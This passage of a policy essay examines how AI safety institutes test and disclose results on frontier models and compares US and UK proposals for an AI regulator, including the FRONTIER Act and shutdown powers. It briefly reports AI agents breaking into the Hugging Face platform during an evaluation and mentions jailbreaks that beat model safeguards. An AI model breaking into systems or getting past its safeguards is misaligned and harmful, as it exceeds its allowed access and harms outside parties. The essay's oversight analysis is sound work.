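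A further rule covers contested cases that open from 3 December 2026. The NRC expects to finish most of them in 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hearings will start soon after a board admits a contention instead of waiting for the staff's review, so objectors will have less time. The staff will no longer have to give the parties a hearing file of documents relevant to the case, so a small group will have more searching to do. The NRC kept its rules on who has standing to object and dropped a plan to limit representation by people who are not lawyers.

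### How AI institutes handle test results

AI developers don't apply for a licence, so there is no licensing file. They give institutes access to their models under voluntary agreements, and the public learns little about the terms. When CAISI announced its agreements with three developers in May 2026, it did not publish them, but it said that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed and that testing can take place in classified settings.

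These terms exist for practical reasons. Testers want the safeguards off because a model's refusal to answer hides what it can do, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. But the results describe a version that no customer uses, and a company can fairly object if a newspaper presents them as facts about its product. In classified settings, testers can use questions based on real weapons work, and the detailed results are then usually secret too.

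The institute reports its findings to the developer first, so that the company can fix faults before release. The institute may then publish a report, usually with the company's agreement, or the developer may summarize the findings in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The developer chooses which findings to include in the card and how to describe them.

UK AISI's results have reached the public through its joint reports in 2024 and through developers' own documents in 2026. In its February 2024 approach to evaluations, the institute said it would publish selected results but keep its detailed methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It can report more easily on models with public weights because it can test them without anyone's permission.

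Freedom of information law gives the public only partial access to CAISI's records because it exempts confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information can qualify for this exemption without proof that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The NRC's rule still requires companies to address that harm when they ask the agency to withhold information.

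The EU gives its officials more information, but the public gets only a little more. Most large developers have signed a code of practice under the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the market, and they may remove only what national security law protects. The public gets at most a summary written by the company, which has to publish it only if that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Officials must protect trade secrets. Anyone can ask the European Commission for the full report, but it can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The applicant can challenge a refusal in court, though the ruling would probably come after the company had replaced the model.

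The table compares what an outsider could learn from the Long Mott file with what they can usually learn about a pre-release AI test.

| Question | Long Mott | Pre-release AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Is a review under way? | Public from the first weeks | Known only if the institute or the company mentions it |
| What does the company claim? | The application, with marked gaps | The system card, on or after release |
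| What did the examiners ask for? | Written questions and the audit plan | Usually unknown |
| What did they conclude? | The safety evaluation | A summary, if anyone publishes one |
| Who disagreed? | Both sides' filings and the board's rulings | Usually unknown |
| What is missing? | Marked redactions, with reasons on file | Unknown, because nobody has to mark the gaps |

CAISI has published far fewer evaluations than it has completed. An outsider who finds no report on a model cannot tell whether CAISI found no problems, found serious ones, or never tested it.

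### Sorting one evaluation into three tiers

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British institutes had tested beforehand. Four weeks later the institutes published a joint report covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. The first three rows below classify the kinds of facts the report made public. The other rows classify material that can stay in the testers' files after such a test.

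| Content | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which institutes tested the model, and in which areas | Everyone, on release day | It gives no help to an attacker, and customers are deciding whether to use the model |
| Score on 40 public hacking challenges: 32.5 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model | Everyone, on release day | The challenges are public, so others can repeat the test |
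| Publicly known jailbreaks beat the built-in safeguards in most cases | Everyone, on release day | Attackers already have the methods, and customers need the warning |
| A new jailbreak that the testers invented | Everyone, after a delay | The company needs time to fix it |
| Private test questions | Cleared reviewers, until the institute retires them | A developer could train its next model on them |
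| Detailed answers about biological weapons | Cleared reviewers only | They might help someone build one |
| How the company built the model | Cleared reviewers only | It is a trade secret, but reviewers may need it to judge the test |

The delay needs a fixed limit, or it will last as long as the company likes. Software security researchers often allow 90 days, which gives:

publication date = the earlier of the date of the fix and the date of the institute's warning + 90 days

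If the institute warns the company on 10 October and the company fixes the flaw on 1 December, the institute publishes on 1 December. If the company does nothing, the 90-day limit expires on 8 January. The institute should then announce that the flaw remains unfixed, but withhold the method if it would still help attackers. Delaying publication does not work for a model with public weights, because a fix cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. For those models, the institute should report before the developer publishes the weights.

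The hardest finding to classify as public or confidential is that a model gives a beginner real help with a weapon. Publishing it could show criminals which model to try, but they would probably try the leading models anyway, and customers and legislators cannot respond to a danger they have not heard of. The institute should publish the conclusion on the day the model is released and show the evidence only to cleared reviewers.

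The institute, not the company, should decide what to withhold from the public version. The company could request withholding as it would at the NRC, by marking the material and giving its reasons in writing. A judge or information commissioner could hear urgent appeals. Every omission should carry a label, such as "trade secret" or "unfixed flaw", so that readers know what kind of information is missing.

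The cleared reviewers should include members of the outside review committee and a few experts nominated by public-interest groups. Waterkeeper's seven readers are a good precedent, since they were on the side of the company's opponent. Classified results are more difficult, because the government grants security clearances and could refuse them to its critics. The statute should at least give the legislature's intelligence committee access to classified results.

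### What an AI institute should always publish

Some facts about a test reveal almost nothing that an attacker or competitor could use. The public should always be able to learn that a test took place, what it covered, who paid, whether the developer acted on the findings, and which ministers and companies contacted the institute about it. A register entry for an invented test could read:

> The developer released the model on 3 March. The institute had access for 14 days before release, through the developer's servers, with safeguards reduced. It tested the model's abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and its safeguards. It asked to test the developer's internal version, and the developer declined. The institute paid its own costs, apart from computing worth $90,000 that the developer supplied. It reported two serious findings on 24 February. The developer fixed one before release, and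 the other remains open. On 26 February the developer asked for a change of wording, which the institute refused. On 27 February the minister's office asked for the results and received them.

Keeping such a register would take little work. If each entry took one working day, one person could have recorded CAISI's first 40 evaluations in eight weeks. An institute could start a register without new legislation, if its ministers or the White House allowed it.

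Companies could reasonably object that listing an unreleased model in the register would reveal their plans. The institute can wait until the model is released, or list it under a code name if it has not come out within six months. It should not leave unreleased models out altogether, because companies also use them internally. While access is voluntary, there is also a real risk that a company that disliked the register would stop cooperating, but it would have to explain to its customers why it withdrew over the few facts listed.

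Ministers and companies are likely to resent the contact log most. It should record the date of each contact, the people involved, the subject and any request to change, delay or drop a finding. The NRC's rule on private messages covers only contested cases. An AI institute has none, so its log should cover every test. The log will still miss unreported phone calls, so the lead evaluator should sign a statement with each report, either that nobody outside the team asked for a change or that the log lists everyone who did. Staff should be able to add entries without a manager's approval, and a manager who deletes one should face a penalty.

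## Comparing the proposals for an AI agency

By December 2026 neither Congress nor the British Parliament had created an AI regulator, although legislators, officials, company heads and academics had proposed several. The American proposals differ most in whether a public commission, an industry-funded body, private auditors or the security agencies would run the tests. In Britain the main disagreement is whether one regulator should cover all AI or only frontier models.

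### A commission like the NRC

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, proposes a commission of five members and a chair in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), published on 11 September. He prefers a group to a single head because it deliberates more and brings in more views. The commission could investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of being created, perhaps in classified and unclassified versions.

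Sunstein calls his 16 points tentative and leaves open two of the most important questions, whether the commission should license companies and whether companies should fund it. His outline does not cover hiring, cooling-off rules or who would run the tests. Representative Ro Khanna, who questioned the Commerce Department about CAISI in August, has also called for a commission like the NRC.

This model is attractive because NRC commissioners can disagree in print, staff put their reasoning on a docket, and outsiders can ask for a hearing. But those features come from separate statutes and rules, so Congress would have to copy them as well as the five-seat commission.

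After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Sunstein thinks it unlikely that Congress can make the commission independent, so he proposes relying on a public promise from the president. Without removal protection, the commission would be as slow as other committees but have little of the independence that usually justifies the slowness. Sunstein would also have the commission consult the defence and state departments and the White House budget office in some cases. That is sensible for an emergency order, but it gives the defence department, which is a large customer for AI, early influence over decisions about its suppliers. Requiring a written record of each consultation on the docket would limit the harm.

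A commission would also be slow to start. The NRC opened three months after President Ford signed its statute, but it inherited a working staff from the Atomic Energy Commission, while an AI commission could inherit about 30 people from CAISI. Sunstein's example of a recent agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took up its powers a year after its 2010 statute, and the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013.

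### A body that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg, from unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The regulator would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokers. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it. The sources said the plan would address AI companies' complaints about the government's improvised restrictions in June and give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards.

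FINRA's authority works in four steps:

1. Congress lets the SEC register a private association of brokers, and requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it.
2. FINRA writes rules for its members, and the SEC approves them.
3. FINRA examines the members, and can fine or expel them.
4. A punished firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar idea the same week. According to Eastland and Cook, a board of independent technical experts would review models for a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would pay for the staff and the computing, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Their support is weak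 evidence that the plan is good, since companies might welcome an examiner because it is competent or because they pay it.

An industry-funded body could pay much more than the federal salary scale, buy its own computing power and start work without waiting for an appropriation. It might also gain some protection from *Slaughter*, because FINRA's governors are not federal officials and the president cannot dismiss them.

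That protection depends on the body staying private. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees corporate auditors as part of the government, since the SEC appoints its members. If the SEC appointed an AI board, its members would probably lose their protection from the president. If the companies chose the board, the president could not dismiss it, but five developers would be choosing their own examiners. Five companies could agree on a position more easily than FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms, which have competing interests. FINRA's rules also require its board to have more public than industry governors.

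The courts also limit what a private regulator may do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body would presumably need the SEC's review before it could keep a model off the market, and the SEC's staff are experts in markets, not in malware or biology. The SEC's mission also includes helping companies raise capital. Eastland and Cook noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public, so the SEC would be overseeing the safety of companies it was also supposed to help raise money.

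The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded and agreed to fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced operators to evaluate one another's plants and keeps the evaluations confidential, but plants with poor ratings can pay more for insurance. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had slept on duty. INPO then harshly criticized the plant's owner, which helped force out the company's senior managers. INPO has been useful partly because the NRC can close a plant. An industry-funded AI body without a public regulator behind it would share INPO's secrecy, but its members would not face the threat of closure that makes utilities listen to INPO.

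### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, with the power to license private auditors (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

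The bill calls them independent verification organisations. They would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The process would run as follows:

1. The developer chooses a licensed auditor and pays it.
2. The developer gives the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including for models it uses only internally.
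3. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the auditor has another seven to judge whether they are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each redaction.
6. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

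Several of these details are good. The developer cannot edit the report before the government sees it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. If models that an auditor approved turn out to be unsafe, the Under Secretary must revoke the auditor's licence, unless the auditor had warned of the fault and the developer ignored the warning. The Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss, would report every year on whether the auditors are independent of the industry.

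The main weakness in the bill as introduced is that the developer hires its own auditor. Auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity protects honest firms that might otherwise refuse the work, but it leaves losing a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

**The safety standard.** Auditors would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Let *B* be the benefits, *M* the damage from a catastrophe and *p* its probability. Read literally, the test is:

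*p* × *M* < *B*, or *p* < *B* ÷ *M*

If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion and the developer forecasts $100 billion in benefits from the model, the test accepts any probability of catastrophe below 5 per cent. If the forecast rises to $1 trillion, it accepts any probability below 50 per cent. No sensible auditor would apply the formula so crudely, but the definition sets no fixed limit that would let an auditor reject a generous forecast. The NRC must secure adequate protection regardless of cost, so a generous forecast of benefits cannot weaken that duty.

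**Speed.** The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire an auditor would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first auditor with capacity to take on work. If that licence took three months and the auditor reported six months after starting, the first report could arrive 27 months after enactment (6 + 3 + 12 + 6). The Under Secretary could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing nobody. The bill's other requirements would start sooner. A reporting system for serious incidents is due after 180 days, and the emergency powers have no delay.

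**Money and staff.** The FRONTIER Act contains no appropriation, and its fees cover only the cost of a public register of developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for giving the new office no hiring authority and having no section that establishes it. It also argues that starting a new office instead of using CAISI will make the 180-day deadline harder to meet. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest and funding rules for the auditors, but the bill has no cooling-off rule for the officials who license them.

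**Control after *Slaughter*.** The Under Secretary would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. A president could therefore press the Under Secretary to cover fewer companies, but covering more would require Congress to act. The bill also lets state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. This may be the bill's most durable protection, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold.

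### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed in June

The bill would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new written finding. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

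These rules would have improved on Anthropic's treatment in June by requiring the government to give the company a description of the risk and the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and to send congressional committees a copy of the order within three days. But the public might still have learned little, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, their renewals and decisions to rescind an order. The restrictions lasted 18 days, well within the life of a provisional order. The Secretary would have published a reason when rescinding the order, but nothing if it had lapsed.

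Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using these powers. But the Commerce Department described its concern in June as one of national security, and an administration could avoid the bill's procedure by giving that reason again. Congress could prevent this by extending the rule to any restriction based on what a model can do.

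### Trahan's November revisions

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. In the United States, only state governments can still firmly protect regulators from dismissal, so the bill would leave a state commission with that protection much less to do.

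The June draft would have gone further and overridden state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. After the sponsors narrowed the override clause, he said in a press release on Capitol Releases that the FRONTIER Act still had flaws but was by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also came to support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

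Trahan has since proposed revisions that go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that, according to a summary she released on 19 November, the revisions would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. They would also require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary and have the government assign evaluators to developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

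Government assignment would be the most valuable change, because a company could no longer drop an auditor for a harsh report. But the government could then drop one for the same reason, so the bill would need a neutral method of assignment, such as choosing at random from qualified firms. Senate confirmation would help to keep out unsuitable nominees but would not stop a president from dismissing the Under Secretary later. On keeping stronger state laws, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law protects people more. If the Under Secretary decides, the president will have influence over that too, so a court would be a safer choice.

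### Testing by the security agencies

Two other House bills would give new powers to existing security agencies. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) review their most powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

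He is right about clearances, and the bill would give the government compulsory access before release, which CAISI has never had. It would also avoid the delay of building a new agency. But the NSA belongs to the defence department, which buys AI models, and it could classify an embarrassing result. The bill also allows release if the government misses its deadline. An NSA short of testers could approve a model by letting the deadline pass, and a developer would gain by answering its questions slowly. The countdown should pause while the agency waits for information from the developer, and a missed deadline should send the model to another reviewer instead of approving it.

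The government already divides its voluntary testing among several offices, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) lists six offices that the June executive order put in charge of classified cyber benchmarks, including NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep a way of shutting down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day. The bill creates no testing body, so the department would rely on the companies' incident reports. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that occur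 outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but might not have covered it.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, according to Lau and colleagues. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported in September that senators including John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising a 2023 safety bill. It also reported that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A ban would still need an agency to decide which systems it covered.

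### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. On 4 October the president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, to head a new Super Intelligence Force.

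The accord's advantage is speed. Companies could begin the next day, while the FRONTIER Act's first audit report might take more than two years. The accord could also give auditors practice before there is a law. But an auditor working under the accord has only the access that the company allows, and a company that breaks its promise risks the president's displeasure and some bad publicity. The accord also doesn't protect a company from the president, who could demand more from one signatory than another without publishing a reason. Congress did not create the accord or the Force, so the next president could end both on the first day in office.

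Clayton's two jobs also conflict. The intelligence agencies use AI and have reasons to keep its weaknesses secret. As head of the Force, he should want companies and customers to learn about those weaknesses quickly.

### The American designs side by side

The table compares the proposals to create a new American body. The first six rows follow the six nuclear safeguards, and the last two cover control of the tests and the power to stop a model. "Unspecified" means Sunstein's outline, the bill or Bloomberg's report contains nothing on the point.

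| Question | Sunstein's commission | Industry-funded body (Treasury plan, Hassabis) | FRONTIER Act, with Trahan's changes where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A separate commission | Treasury: under the SEC. Hassabis: under federal oversight | The Commerce Department |
| Leadership | Five members, independent if the courts allow it | Treasury: unspecified. Hassabis: a board of technical experts, with appointments unspecified | One Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints; Trahan would add Senate confirmation |
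| Money | Perhaps a compulsory charge on companies | Treasury: unspecified. Hassabis: industry | Fees for the register only; developers pay their auditors |
| Expertise | Unspecified | Treasury: industry input. Hassabis: the board, agencies and national laboratories | Licensed auditors, with expert panels to advise on licences |
| Staff rules | Unspecified | Unspecified | Conflict rules for auditors; no new ones for officials |
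| Openness | A report on dangers, perhaps partly classified | Unspecified | Redacted audit reports; the government's copies are exempt from freedom of information law |
| Who controls the tests | Unspecified | Treasury: unspecified. Hassabis: the board, with government | Auditors propose their methods and the Under Secretary approves them; Trahan would have government assign the evaluators |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders | Unspecified | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |

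The proposals have the fewest provisions on staff rules, although the people who run the tests will often have come from the companies and may want to return. Provisions on funding are almost as sparse. Without an appropriation or a wider fee, the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would start with a legal deadline and no obvious way to pay the lawyers and engineers needed to meet it.

None of the designs gives its leaders reliable protection from the president. *Slaughter* rules it out for a commission with enforcement powers, the Commerce Department's officials never had it, and a private board could have it only by being less of a public body. Congress would therefore do better to ask which parts of each design would survive a hostile president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the state attorneys general and the Government Accountability Office's yearly report would. A reputable auditor's findings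 might, because the law requires developers to publish them. Sunstein's outline has no equivalent yet, though Congress could add one. The industry-funded body would also survive, but the companies funding it would have the most influence over it.

The FRONTIER Act is the best starting point, mainly because it has a text that legislators can amend. It should require audits to start on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has a licence, allow the thresholds to be lowered as well as raised, and require provisional orders to be published within days. CAISI should recheck a sample of each auditor's tests, which would give the government its own evidence and make careless auditors easier to catch. A commission could take over the Under Secretary's powers later if Congress decided that the extra deliberation was worth the delay.

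### What Congress can pass

None of the bills had become law by 1 December. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that its co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. But the House had only one week of business left before the elections. Lieu's shutdown bill, which he wants passed before this Congress ends, remains in the Homeland Security Committee. The separate bill that would write CAISI into law passed the House Science Committee in June. Under the House Science Committee (2026) text, the Commerce Secretary would still choose the centre's director.

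Bills that have not passed when the new Congress opens in January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. A president who opposes guardrails can still veto a bill. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

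Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. She could then write a stronger bill more easily, but it would be harder to enact. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings where both parties are interested, but predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trahan would probably gain more from Republican votes than from a complete ban on overriding state laws. Giving up government assignment of auditors would be a worse concession, because the largest developers would then keep control over who tests them.

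### One regulator or a narrow one in Britain

Britain's constitutional position is simpler because Parliament can protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal. Parliamentary committees disagree about what an AI regulator should cover. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee backed a flexible regulator for frontier models.

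A single regulator would help people harmed by ordinary uses of AI, such as a rejected job applicant who does not know whether an employer, a software company or a data protection rule is to blame. It could also build up expertise that the existing regulators each have to find separately. But Britain's data protection regulator receives around 40,000 complaints a year, and an AI regulator handling as many individual cases could easily neglect the few companies whose models pose the largest risks. Those companies would have the best lawyers, and people would not file complaints about accidents that had not yet happened.

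A frontier regulator would be smaller and quicker to set up, and its leaders would know what they were supposed to prevent. It would leave most everyday harms with existing regulators, which know their sectors but may lack AI engineers. Like AISI, it would have trouble getting access to models that companies build abroad.

Neither proposal would take effect quickly. The government published its plan for regulating online harms in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not enforce the first main duties until March 2025. A frontier bill would be much shorter than that act and could also put AISI on a statutory footing. The narrow regulator is therefore the better first step, if its statute lets Parliament add duties later without merging the testers into the regulator, as ControlAI's plan would. The human rights committee's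 concerns would still need an answer in the meantime. Requiring existing regulators to pass AI complaints to the right one among them would help the job applicant without a new agency.
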